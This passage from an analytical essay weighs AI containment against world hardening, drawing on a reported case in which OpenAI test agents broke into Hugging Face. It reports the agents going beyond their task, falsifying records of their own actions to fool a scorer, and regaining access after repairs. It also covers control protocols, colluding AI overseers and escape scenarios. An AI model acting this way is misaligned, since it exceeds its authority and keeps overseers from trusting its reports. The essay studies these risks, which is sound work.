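Woodward is therefore right that the agents had a narrow goal. But some of them recognised in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task and went ahead anyway, so it is hard to say they were simply doing what they were asked. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report left out the exact instructions the agents received, which would help settle the matter. There was also too much material for three people to read, so Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of it to AI agents that were often unreliable.

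Cotra (2026), one of the three investigators, draws a much more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, calling the incident "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover" compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier. The percentage is a personal impression, and it is hard to say what would count as half of a takeover. The reasons behind it are more persuasive. The agents cooperated on a large scale, some risked failing their own tasks to help the group, and they put a lot of work into falsifying the records of their own actions. About 7% of the records the investigators examined contained small falsifications.

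The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people, and made little effort to hide from OpenAI. Cotra worries that later agents will hide better, and that people may not get another warning this clear. If so, people might not notice such behavior until it is too late.

Security expert Bruce Schneier concludes in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* that all attempts to control AI are futile and that policy should turn to defence. He argues that other models could have carried out the same hack, and that national rules cannot restrain open-weight models.

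The open-weight part of this argument is strong, but it was just as strong before the attack. The attack shows less about containment in general than Schneier suggests. OpenAI's sandbox had a route to the outside, the company had relaxed the models' safeguards, and people at the company had seen the agents misbehaving for weeks. Joshua Saxe, co-founder of the start-up Abundant Security, thinks OpenAI should probably have used an air gap. Stephen Casper of Harvard says the agents appear to have been neither well sandboxed nor well monitored. OpenAI repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal set-up and instructions, and found that this could make its models over 100 times less likely to break into infrastructure. The company made that measurement itself, after the attack, but the result fits the view that this containment was unusually weak.

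The software developer Simon Willison (2026) takes a narrower lesson from the refusals. His *OpenAI's accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* calls the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to AI models makes it harder to secure software. Hugging Face's experience supports this, though the company finished its analysis quickly with another model. A hospital without its own AI specialists or powerful servers would have found it much harder to switch.

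The attack is also a poor test of what hardening can achieve. OpenAI describes the systems its agents attacked as "hardened production environments", but Hugging Face was an ordinary company with ordinary commercial security. According to noze, the intruders gained administrator access to several groups of servers because somebody had mistakenly given a shared account far too much authority. Nobody had proved Hugging Face's key components correct or rebuilt its systems the way HACMS rebuilt the helicopter. Since the agents were only trying to pass a test, the limited damage does not show that Hugging Face could withstand an AI trying to destroy it.

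### Preparing for a failed containment

*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a RAND report by Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), had identified some of these weaknesses a year earlier. It examined how companies and governments would respond if people could no longer restrain an AI, and found no agreement on the best warning signs and no clear thresholds in AI companies' safety plans for when such an incident should trigger an emergency response. OpenAI's on-call staff faced that kind of decision on 27 June and let the test continue.

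The RAND report recommends that developers set rules in advance for passing warnings to senior staff, and practise using them. For example, a lab could decide that any unauthorised internet access stops all related tests until a senior person has reviewed it. Such a rule would probably have stopped OpenAI's tests in May. It would also stop some harmless tests, and staff would be tempted to weaken it after a few false alarms, so regular practice matters.

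Somani and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report incidents, and to protect employees who raise concerns. They warn that ordinary security tools may not be enough, and that a response may fail if an AI has already gained control of significant resources.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) deals with much worse cases than the July incident. It uses a definition of loss of control from the International AI Safety Report, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The July incident probably doesn't meet that definition. OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and halted all training and use of the research model on 25 July. This was expensive and disruptive, but the company still controlled the computers on which the agents ran.

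If regaining control is extremely costly but possible, Gruetzemacher would have responders work in three steps:

1. **Isolate the AI** by cutting off what it needs to operate, such as data centres, networks or electricity. Gruetzemacher calls this step containment, although it comes after an escape.
2. **Neutralise the threat** before restoring those services, because a dormant copy could start up again.
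3. **Recover** by repairing the damage from both the AI and the response.

OpenAI's experience shows why the second step matters. It repaired the compromised service in early July and restarted the tests, but the agents got out again. On 19 July, agents running a different model found material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to regain administrator access.

The right way to isolate an AI depends on whether it is resisting. Gruetzemacher calls a loss of control adversarial if an AI deliberately undermines human control, and accidental if it results from interactions among many systems. For accidental cases, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers, like the rules that halt trading when a stock market falls too fast. An adversarial AI would adapt to a fixed response, so people need to plan a series of increasingly drastic measures. They would first monitor more closely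 and isolate particular systems, then shut down networks and deny the AI computing power, and switch off power grids and factories only as a last resort.

The July agents don't fit neatly into either group. Unplanned cooperation between agents is one of Gruetzemacher's examples of an accident, but these agents also found new ways around OpenAI's repairs, as an adversary would. Gruetzemacher accepts that the categories can overlap. A lab that isn't sure which kind it is facing would be safer assuming that the agents will adapt and keeping them switched off until it understands how they got out.

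No response plan can help if regaining control is impossible, so preventive work has to happen before control is lost. Gruetzemacher suggests physical switches that let people shut down energy infrastructure, and hardware that stops autonomous machines from acting without authorisation. These are forms of world hardening, meant to make it possible to regain control, even if doing so is extremely costly.

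Another kind of preparation makes the response less harmful. Shutting down a power grid could kill people who depend on medical equipment and disrupt supplies of food and medicine, so a government would likely hesitate to order it, especially if it suspected a false alarm. With backup power and reserves, it could order a shutdown with less fear of the consequences.

Gruetzemacher deliberately leaves out how people would detect a loss of control and confirm that it was real. But OpenAI took eight weeks to understand what its agents were doing, and once it did, in July, it could stop them soon afterward. Better communication between the team that saw the agents in May and the people responding in July might have shortened that delay, but an off switch for the power grid would not have.

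## Would either strategy hold against a superintelligence?

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though most of their actions failed and OpenAI's staff had seen them misbehaving weeks earlier. A superintelligence would make fewer mistakes and might give no warning that people could recognise. Some computer scientists say they have proved that nobody can contain one. Two researchers at RAND, however, think mathematics and physics set limits that even a superintelligence could not exceed.

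### Strategies that people cannot foresee or recognise

Carlsmith thinks the main difficulty is "superhuman strategies", which people either could not have thought of or cannot recognise as dangerous while an AI is carrying them out. Similarly, a beginner playing chess against a grandmaster can see every move but may not notice an attack until it is too late to stop it.

People can't build defences in advance against a strategy they can't foresee. Defenders may still stop it if they recognise it in progress, but if they don't, both containment and hardening fail. Carlsmith therefore expects people would need superhuman help to contain a superintelligence or harden the world against one, unless defence turns out to have a large natural advantage.

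It would also be hard to test whether the barriers were good enough. If a red team fails to breach them, that is only weak evidence that they would stop a far more capable attacker. Even an equally capable attacker might think of something the red team missed. Carlsmith suggests testing a dangerous route in pieces. If an escape takes five steps, the red team can attempt each one separately, so that no single success lets it out. A lab could also test a replica of its systems, but the replica might lack the property that a superintelligence would exploit in the real systems.

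A stronger claim is that only another superintelligent agent could stop a superintelligent agent. If so, the defence would create a new danger, because the two agents could work together to take over.

Carlsmith thinks superhuman help with defence might come from a combination of people and weaker or more specialised AIs, rather than a single superintelligent agent. Some defences may also give the defender such a large advantage that it needn't match the attacker's intelligence. And two AIs can't conspire without some way to coordinate, so an AI that fixes security flaws at a biology lab in Indonesia may have no practical way to plot with a superintelligence on OpenAI's servers.

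Labs could also make conspiracy risky by sending an AI overseer fake attacks and checking that it reports them. An overseer that secretly wants to help the attacker but can't tell which attacks are fake must either report them all, including the real one, or risk being caught letting a fake one through. But a superintelligent overseer might tell the difference, and Carlsmith considers it very risky to depend on one whose motives nobody can trust.

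Carlsmith concludes that people should be very sceptical of any safety plan that needs barriers to hold against a superintelligence. Imperfect barriers could still help, because an AI with only mildly bad goals might not attempt something likely to fail.

### What the halting problem rules out

*Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) argues that total containment is impossible even in principle. The argument is based on the halting problem. Some computer programs finish and others run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly predict which will happen for every program and every input.

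Alfonseca and colleagues call a superintelligence containable if a guard can stop it whenever there is reason to predict that it will harm humans, and let it act otherwise. Such a guard needs a harm checker, which takes any program and any input and always gives a correct answer of "harmful" or "harmless". Their proof that no such checker can exist goes as follows:

1. Suppose that a perfect harm checker exists.
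2. Take any program, T, and any input for it. Write a new program that first runs T on that input, sealed off from the outside world, and then does something harmful.
3. The new program gets to the harmful part only if T finishes. It is therefore harmful if T finishes and harmless if T runs forever.
4. Give the new program to the checker. If the answer is "harmful", T finishes. If the answer is "harmless", T never does.
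5. The checker has now solved the halting problem for T. Since T could be any program, this contradicts Turing's proof, so the checker cannot exist.

Alfonseca and colleagues apply this to a superintelligence by assuming that it could run any program, so that predicting its behaviour is as hard as predicting the behaviour of every program.

The proof is valid, but it shows much less than the paper's title suggests. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, explains that the result is about checking arbitrary programs, whereas engineers need to check particular programs, which they can design to be easy to check. Similarly, no procedure can prove or disprove every mathematical statement, but people have still proved Pythagoras' theorem. An AI's designers could also prevent it from running arbitrary programs. Even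 *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which is generally pessimistic about containment, accepts that the proof works only for arbitrary programs.

CSER adds that writing a program whose behaviour is unpredictable in principle takes deliberate effort. This is reassuring about ordinary software but less so about a hostile superintelligence, which might make that effort.

A guard can deal with such programs by blocking everything it cannot verify. The contradiction depends on the definition of "containable", which requires the guard to let every harmless action through. Suppose we drop that requirement, so that the checker may also return "cannot tell" and the guard blocks whatever gets that result. The checker can then return "cannot tell" for the program from step 2 without working out whether T finishes. The guard will sometimes block a harmless program, which makes the AI less useful but no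 more dangerous. A proof checker works this way, rejecting any program that comes without a valid proof.

*On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar guard that examines each of an AI's outputs and replaces any it does not approve with a safe default. The guard can do this only if the AI finishes producing the output. A chatbot will finish if its developer limits the length of its answers, but an agent could keep choosing new actions forever, so it also needs a limit on its total number of steps. The paper also proposes designing AIs so that they always end in one of a small number of final states, perhaps 32, which specialists could study one by one.

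Checking each output as it appears is far easier than checking the whole AI in advance. An input of only 1,000 bits can take 2^1,000 forms, or about 10^301, so nobody could test them all. But the guard still has to recognise a harmful output, which brings back the problem of superhuman strategies. There also has to be a safe default. In Carlsmith's example, an AI is fighting a war, and if its owners freeze it because they suspect a takeover, the enemy may invade.

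*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) extends the computability argument to AIs that rewrite their own programs. Even if a verifier has certified an AI's current version, no general method can predict whether the next version will be safe. Adding a second AI as a supervisor doesn't help, because a supervisor capable of judging the first would also need checking.

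Gumbau Mezquita also proves that if a verifier examines a finite set of situations and approves any program that behaves well in all of them, some program will behave well in those situations and badly in all others. A superintelligence might write such a program on purpose. The proof assumes that the set is fixed and known in advance, so a lab could choose its tests at random and keep them secret, but that would help only if the bad behaviour were common enough to find. If a program misbehaves in one situation in a million, 1,000 random tests have about a 0.1% chance of revealing it.

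Gumbau Mezquita concludes that containment always means giving up generality, speed or exactness. A lab can forbid an AI to rewrite itself, make it wait after each rewrite until a check is complete, or accept some chance of error. Each option has drawbacks, but all are possible. Alfonseca and colleagues themselves accept that an imperfect checker might have an arbitrarily small error rate above zero, and security engineers have never achieved a zero error rate for anything else.

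### Limits on any attacker

Vermeer and Heitzenrater propose the opposite hypothesis in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?*. They argue that even a superintelligence is bound by the limits of computation, information theory and physics, and that engineers may be able to build reliable safeguards on those limits. They aim to make attacks take enough time and resources that people can notice and respond, but don't promise a perfect defence.

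For example, physics sets a minimum energy that an ordinary computer needs to erase one bit of information. Even if an attacker could test each 256-bit key using only that much energy at room temperature, testing every possible key would take the Sun's entire output for more than 10^22 years. This rules out trying every key, though the attacker might find a mathematical shortcut or steal the key.

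Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate their approach with two people, Alice and Bob, who want to exchange a message while an AI called AIvan tries to intercept it. AIvan's assumed abilities grow step by step, from finding keys stored on a computer to inventing new physics. Alice and Bob respond by adding defences:

- They move their keys offline, so that AIvan cannot get them by breaking into a computer.
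- They put equipment inside a Faraday cage, a metal enclosure that blocks radio signals, so that stray signals don't give the keys away.
- They switch to post-quantum algorithms, which are codes designed to resist quantum computers.
- They use a one-time pad, a code whose key is truly random, at least as long as the message and never reused.

The one-time pad is the most secure of these codes. Suppose Bob works at a water plant and Alice wants him to set a valve to OPEN. She moves each letter forward in the alphabet by a secret random number from 0 to 25, starting again at A after Z. If the numbers are 9, 2, 17 and 20, OPEN becomes XRVH. Bob has the same numbers and moves the letters back.

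AIvan can try all 456,976 possible keys, but this only gives it every possible four-letter message. The key 9, 2, 17, 20 turns XRVH into OPEN, and the equally likely key 5, 10, 1, 14 turns it into SHUT. For each possible message, exactly one key would have produced XRVH. Seeing XRVH therefore tells AIvan nothing about which message Alice sent. If M is the message and C the coded text, then for every message *m* and coded text *c*:

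P(M = *m* | C = *c*) = P(M = *m*)

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, published a proof of this in 1949. The proof holds for an attacker of any intelligence or computing power, because the coded text alone does not contain enough information to recover the message.

But the pad protects only the message's content. AIvan can still see that Alice sent something, when she sent it and how long it was. It can also change the message. If AIvan guesses that XRVH means OPEN, it can send BJLN instead, which Bob will read as SHUT. Alice can guard against this by adding a tag computed with another secret key, and mathematicians have proved limits on any attacker's chance of forging such a tag. She and Bob must also exchange keys safely beforehand, which is practical for a few important connections but not for the whole internet.

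A one-time pad is more useful for hardening than for containment. It can hide commands to a water plant from an AI. A lab can also use one to keep secrets from its own AI, but the AI is useful only if people read its answers, and encryption can't make a persuasive answer safe to read.

AIvan could also try to persuade Alice to reveal the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that persuasion is uncertain and risks exposing the attacker, and that defenders can make it harder by requiring several people to act together. For example, Alice can split the first number of her key, 9, between two colleagues. She gives one a random number, say 21, and the other 14. These add up to 35, and subtracting 26 gives 9. Neither colleague alone can learn anything about the key, however clever they are, because every possible key is still equally likely.

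Suppose AIvan needs five people to agree and has an independent 20% chance of persuading each. Its chance of persuading all five is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. If it could try 1,000 times without anyone reporting it, its chance of succeeding at least once would rise to about 27%. Reporting suspicious requests therefore matters as much as requiring several people to agree. But nobody knows how persuasive a superintelligence would be, and the same false evidence could sway everyone at once, as with the two engineers at the water plant.

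### What is proved and what is assumed

The safeguards differ in how much of their security anyone has proved:

| Safeguard | What is proved | What defenders still assume |
|---|---|---|
| **One-time pad** | The coded message reveals nothing about its content, however much the attacker can compute | The key is random, secret and used only once |
| **A key split among several people** | Someone with too few pieces learns nothing about the key | The holders will not all give in |
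| **Formally verified software** | The program meets its specification | The specification is right and the hardware behaves as described |
| **Most everyday cryptography** | For some systems, breaking the code is as hard as solving a certain mathematical problem | Nobody can solve that problem quickly |
| **Faraday cage or air gap** | Nothing comparable | Nobody carries data across, and the designers know all the relevant physics |

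Most cryptography depends on problems that mathematicians have failed to solve quickly but haven't proved to be hard. Such a proof would also settle P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with quickly checkable answers can be solved quickly. A practical way to solve all such problems would break most everyday cryptography.

Even a proof that some of these problems are hard might not be enough. As *10 quick takes about AGI* explains, complexity theory is mostly about methods that work for every case of a problem as the problem grows. An attacker only has to solve one particular case, which may be unusually easy.

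In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held assumption in computer science, according to The New York Times article *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of yes or no for each of *n* variables satisfies a list of conditions, each involving three variables. The obvious method is to try all 2^*n* combinations, and the hypothesis was that the time needed by even the best method must grow exponentially with *n*. OpenAI's refutation came with a machine-checked proof, and other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to the computer scientist Lance Fortnow in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic published its own refutation in *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), whose title means that the algorithm's running time grows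 more slowly than any exponential.

A running time that grows slower than exponentially can still be very long, and the refutation alone doesn't break any cipher in common use. An attacker can turn the search for a 128-bit key into a 3-SAT puzzle, but the puzzle also needs variables, often thousands, for the cipher's internal steps. A faster method for 3-SAT may therefore take longer than trying every key. The refutation also leaves P versus NP open and has no effect on the one-time pad.

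Some codes may need longer keys, as has happened before with RSA, which relies on the difficulty of splitting large numbers into their prime factors. Mathematicians have known for decades how to do this in less than exponential time, so RSA's users choose keys of 2,048 bits or more. The refutation of this hypothesis also weakens the argument that a problem must be hard because experts have failed to solve it. A superintelligence would presumably be better at mathematics than the AIs that refuted the hypothesis, so a safeguard meant to stop one should depend on as few unproved assumptions as possible.

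### Machines that demand a proof

*Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes building mathematical limits into the world's machines. Secure hardware would check rules called "provable contracts" before acting. In one example, terrorists want to use AI to make and release a deadly virus. The AI would produce only provably safe designs, and computer chips would not run an AI without a safety certificate. DNA synthesis machines and drones would also need a proof of safety to operate. The terrorists would have to get past all of these checks.

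This plan combines containment with hardening. A chip that cannot run uncertified AI contains that AI wherever someone tries to run it, even if it is a downloaded open-weight model. A DNA machine that works only when given a proof is hardened against people as well as AIs. Tegmark and Omohundro would first secure nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous germs, then AI chips and the factories that make them.

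"Provably Safe Systems: The Only Path to Controllable AGI" (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) considers it unlikely that anyone will prove a large neural network is safe, because its inner workings are too messy. The paper instead proposes using AI to discover useful knowledge and then rewrite it as ordinary code with a proof attached. One proof checker it describes has only 300 lines of code. The paper predicts that AI will become much better at finding proofs, because the share of theorems from one large collection that AI could prove rose from 56.5% in 2020 to 82.6% in 2022.

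The main objection is that a proof covers a mathematical model of a machine, and the real machine may behave differently. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* makes this objection about physical systems in general. In some memory chips, for instance, electrical interference between neighbouring cells can change data that a program has no permission to modify, and a proof that assumes perfect memory doesn't cover this. The problem is worse in biology, because nobody has a model of the human body good enough to prove that a new virus would be harmless.

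Tegmark and Omohundro suggest, as a partial answer, beginning with requirements that are easy to state, such as that a computer should never give access to anyone without valid credentials. They would also write physical security requirements into hardware specifications and have machines check digital signatures as well as proofs. A DNA machine could then accept only sequences that an authorised laboratory had signed, a check that requires no model of the human body. Somebody at the laboratory would still have to decide what to sign, and a superintelligence might deceive that person.

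The claim that it is "provably physically impossible" for such hardware to break its rules goes too far. A proof about the physical hardware always depends on measurements and on assumptions about what an attacker can do to the machine, and a superintelligence is the attacker most likely to find physics that the designers left out.

The plan also needs a worldwide standard. Chips and DNA machines that people already own would keep working without proofs until they were replaced, and a country that made its own hardware could ignore the rules. Tegmark and Omohundro compare the standard to drug regulation, which requires companies to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. But a government can ban an unapproved drug at home without every other country's agreement, while an uncertified AI can attack from abroad.

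### How much would people have to protect?

Critics of the RAND hypothesis point out that human attackers have defeated many of the safeguards it relies on. Stuxnet damaged equipment at an Iranian nuclear site that had no internet connection. Cryptography and Faraday cages don't help if an attacker manipulates someone on the inside. This objection applies to both strategies, because labs and water plants use similar barriers. Vermeer and Heitzenrater can reply that they only want to delay and expose an attacker. But a barrier that delays human spies by a month might delay a superintelligence by much less.

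The weakness of limits on outgoing data is mainly a problem for containment. At the limit of 10 kilobytes a second discussed earlier, a terabyte of weights would take three years to leave a lab, but a persuasive message or a set of instructions for an accomplice could get out in less than a second.

Hardening would require securing far more systems than containment would. Nine countries have nuclear weapons, with roughly 12,000 warheads among them. There are also chemical and biological weapons, nuclear power plants, food and water supplies, and a growing number of self-driving cars. An AI would need to attack only some of these. It might kill 1% of the world's population, about 80 million people, and threaten to kill more unless everyone else obeyed.

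Counting weapons exaggerates the problem somewhat, because many are already hard to use without permission. Launching a nuclear missile, for instance, normally takes several people and authenticated orders, much like the shared control that Vermeer and Heitzenrater recommend. Cars and food factories have much weaker protections and far too many owners for a group of trusted people to control access to each one.

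Both strategies would take time to prepare, but hardening would take longer. Engineers have to re-examine a safeguard each time AI becomes more capable, and installing improvements throughout the world's infrastructure takes years. If AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence in a few months, most of that work would come too late. A lab could strengthen its own containment faster, though reaching the more demanding security levels would also take years.

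Critics also worry about attacks that involve new science. A superintelligence might invent a weapon as unfamiliar as the atomic bomb once was, or establish itself in space and push an asteroid towards the Earth. Cryptography would be useless against either. Containment could prevent such an attack by keeping the AI away from the equipment it needed, but the AI might still get people to build the weapon by persuading them it was something else.

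Hardening might also never happen, because few governments or companies consider an AI takeover a serious enough danger to rebuild their systems against it. Nuclear weapons and laboratories that handle dangerous germs are the most promising places to start, because there are relatively few of them and their owners already expect determined attackers.

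## Can containment buy the time that hardening needs?

Securing the world's laboratories, power grids and water plants would take years, but an AI developer can keep a new model to itself from the day training ends. Some researchers therefore propose using containment to buy time for hardening. A few organisations would hold a dangerous capability for a while and use it to secure other people's systems before attackers get it too.

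### Buffers and sweet spots

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), the AI policy researcher Helen Toner describes an "adaptation buffer", which begins when people can see what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and ends when that capability is widely available. Toner was answering Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding model weights and building safeguards into models.

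Toner thinks this cannot work for long because the cost of matching any fixed level of ability falls quickly, even though the best model of the day costs more and more to train. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Toner compares this to a world where a nuclear bomb needs less uranium every year. Inspectors could watch the enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

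If restrictions only provide time, their value depends on how people use it. Toner suggests training infrastructure operators, building defensive tools with the best available models, and planning how the economy would recover from a major cyberattack. For biology, the suggestions include screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment. Most of this work doesn't need AI. Companies can also give defenders more time by delaying the release of open-weight models, and researchers can help them start sooner by forecasting capabilities earlier.

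Toner's argument is about people who misuse AI, and Toner is much less hopeful that adaptation would work against an AI that tried to take over. Carlsmith considers that danger in *AI for AI safety*, and describes a "sweet spot" in which AIs are strong enough to radically improve humanity's defences but cannot overpower humanity, given the barriers in their way. Better barriers, such as improved sandboxes and better-protected power grids, widen this range by letting people work safely with stronger AIs.

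The plan is to reach the sweet spot and stay there as long as possible while AIs do a huge amount of defensive work, such as fixing software, watching for rogue AIs, developing vaccines and studying how to make the next generation of AIs safe. If governments can slow AI development only briefly, Carlsmith sees a case for doing it at this stage. An earlier pause would use up the limited time before AIs could help much, and a later one would involve working with AIs that could already take over. But Carlsmith admits that people have good reason to distrust anyone who races towards dangerous AI and promises to slow down at the last moment.

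There may also be no sweet spot, because an AI strong enough to transform humanity's defences might already be strong enough to defeat them. This is a particular worry in computer security, where finding a flaw to fix takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Or the sweet spot may be so narrow that developers pass through it in a few months. Carlsmith also worries that the skills needed to speed up AI research will arrive before the skills needed for defence, which would shorten that time further.

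### Project Glasswing

Anthropic has been trying a version of this sequence since 7 April 2026, when it launched Project Glasswing. It considered its model Claude Mythos Preview better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access to the model, instead of releasing it generally, so that they could search important software for flaws first.

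Anthropic (2026) named eleven partners at the launch: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. These organisations produce much of the world's software, but none is a water or power utility. About 50 partners had access in the first weeks, and in June Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more.

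The company withheld both the model and the details of unfixed flaws from the public. Its policy was to report a flaw privately to the people who maintain the software, and normally to publish it after 90 days. In October it replaced Glasswing and a related programme with three levels of access, according to *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* (Todd, 2026). Six months after the launch, security teams still had to pass Anthropic's vetting before they could use its models with reduced safeguards. An unauthorised group had reportedly got around the restrictions in the first month, reaching Mythos Preview through a contractor's access.

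Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports that the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

It is much harder to tell how many of these flaws anyone has fixed. Anthropic publishes figures only for the flaws its own staff look for in open-source software, whose code anyone can read. The security firm VulnCheck reviewed that public ledger in *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). Combining its count with those of Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) gives this picture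 for 2 November:

| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Possible flaws that the models found | 37,966 |
| Possible flaws that outside reviewers checked | 6,376 |
| Flaws that the reviewers confirmed | 6,009 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Flaws marked fixed | 217 |

Maintainers had fixed about 4% of the flaws they knew about. VulnCheck calls the result a staggering failure, but it compares the 217 fixes with all 37,966 findings, which is unfair because maintainers cannot fix flaws that nobody has reported to them. The ledger is also incomplete. VulnCheck found 442 entries in public vulnerability records that credit Anthropic, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing*, a German analysis, that repairs Microsoft or Cisco quietly makes to its own software never appear in the ledger.

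A later count is somewhat better. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) reports that by the end of November, maintainers had confirmed patches for 629 of 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects, or about 12%. Anthropic had meanwhile fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Some of those were probably minor, but the contrast suggests that flaws get fixed much faster when one organisation finds them, owns the software and employs the people who repair it.

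Bruce Schneier criticised the project earlier and more harshly. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he denies that Mythos is better than other models at finding flaws, and objects that Anthropic asks for trust while withholding the details. Publishing the details of thousands of unfixed flaws would be dangerous, but withholding them prevents outsiders from checking most of the 129,000. The best evidence about the sequential strategy therefore comes from the small part of the project that is public.

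### Why fixing is slower than finding

A software flaw stays useful to attackers until someone has confirmed that it is real, reported it, written and tested a fix, and got users to install it. AI has sped up finding flaws far more than it has sped up these later steps. Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding software flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026).

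The first delay is in checking the possible flaws that the models find. Between 26 August and 2 November, the number checked by outside reviewers rose from 5,008 to 6,376, or about 20 a day. In the eight weeks before 2 November, the models found nearly 12,000 more, or about 215 a day. At 20 a day, the reviewers would need more than four years to clear the backlog, even if the models found nothing else. Anthropic would need about ten times as many reviewers to keep up with the new findings.

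In October the company launched OSS Scanner, a free service that sends findings straight to open-source projects that sign up. This removes the queue at Anthropic, but maintainers must now check the findings themselves. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, confirmed six as minor flaws and had yet to assess nine, according to VulnCheck. They therefore spent most of their effort on reports that led to no repair. Other maintainers may fare better, since curl is only one project and outside reviewers had confirmed 94% of the flaws they checked.

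Patches can be quick to write because the models can help with that too. Anthropic includes a suggested patch with its reports where it can, and agrees on a pace with maintainers before sending many reports at once. Installation is harder to speed up, and the 629 confirmed patches protect only the users who have installed them. A power company has to check that a patch won't stop a working turbine, and a flaw in a technical standard may require every manufacturer to change its products.

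### Two clocks

The sequential strategy works only if defenders finish hardening before attackers get a comparable AI. AISI, the British institute, estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at hacking. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. CAISI, the American centre, got a similar result when it compared individual models. It found that GLM-5.2, released in June, was about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

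Glasswing's head start lasted less than five months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August and warned that the model was very good at exploiting flaws. The company held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that some vetted security companies took part in the testing. After that, anyone could download the model. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview.

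Defenders' work takes anything from weeks to decades:

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| **Open-weight models catch up at hacking** | Four to seven months |
| **Fix a serious flaw in maintained software** | Anthropic will soon allow 30 days before it publishes, but some flaws have waited more than 90 |
| **Fix a flaw in critical infrastructure** | No fixed limit. Anthropic agrees a schedule with the supplier |
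| **Prove a small kernel correct** | 11 person-years for seL4, though AI should shorten this |
| **Move old software onto a secure kernel** | Collins Aerospace took the first step eight years after Boeing's helicopter flight |

Five months is therefore enough time to patch a browser, but far too little to replace a power grid's control systems. The strategy could still help the grid if defenders used the time for quicker measures, such as taking controllers off the public internet or practising manual operation. These measures are closer to what Toner had in mind than a search for every flaw.

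Defenders also get new buffers. When attackers obtained a model like Mythos Preview, some defenders already had better ones. Toner accepts that people can sometimes use a newer model to defend against an older one, but only as part of a strategy, because somebody still has to put the defences in place. If a new dangerous capability spreads every five months and each takes a year to defend against, defenders fall further behind every time.

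In *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026), Anthropic announced that from January 2027 it will publish serious flaws after 30 days and others after 45, instead of 90. The old policy assumed that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw in the meantime, but Anthropic now sees others doing so more often. VulnCheck's figures also show an increase, with the ledger listing two duplicates in September and more than 1,600 in November.

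Suppose there is a 5% chance each month that somebody else finds a given flaw. Over 90 days the chance is about 14%, so keeping the flaw secret is fairly safe. If better models raise the monthly chance to 30%, the 90-day chance is about 66%, and a 30-day deadline makes more sense. But if the maintainers miss the deadline, publication tells users and attackers about an unfixed flaw at the same time. Anthropic will make exceptions for infrastructure and other software that takes longer to fix, which is reasonable, but those are also among the systems where an attack would do the most harm.

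The buffer ended when GLM-5.3 became available to download, but by 6 October, more than a month later, nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to it. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, whose argument Blanco summarises, thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of known attacks is some evidence against the direst warnings, but a month is short, and attackers have no reason to reveal which model they used.

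### Can people trust an AI to do the hardening?

People have not yet checked most of the possible flaws that Anthropic's models have found. Letting an AI do more of the checking would clear the backlog faster, but people might have good reason to distrust that AI.

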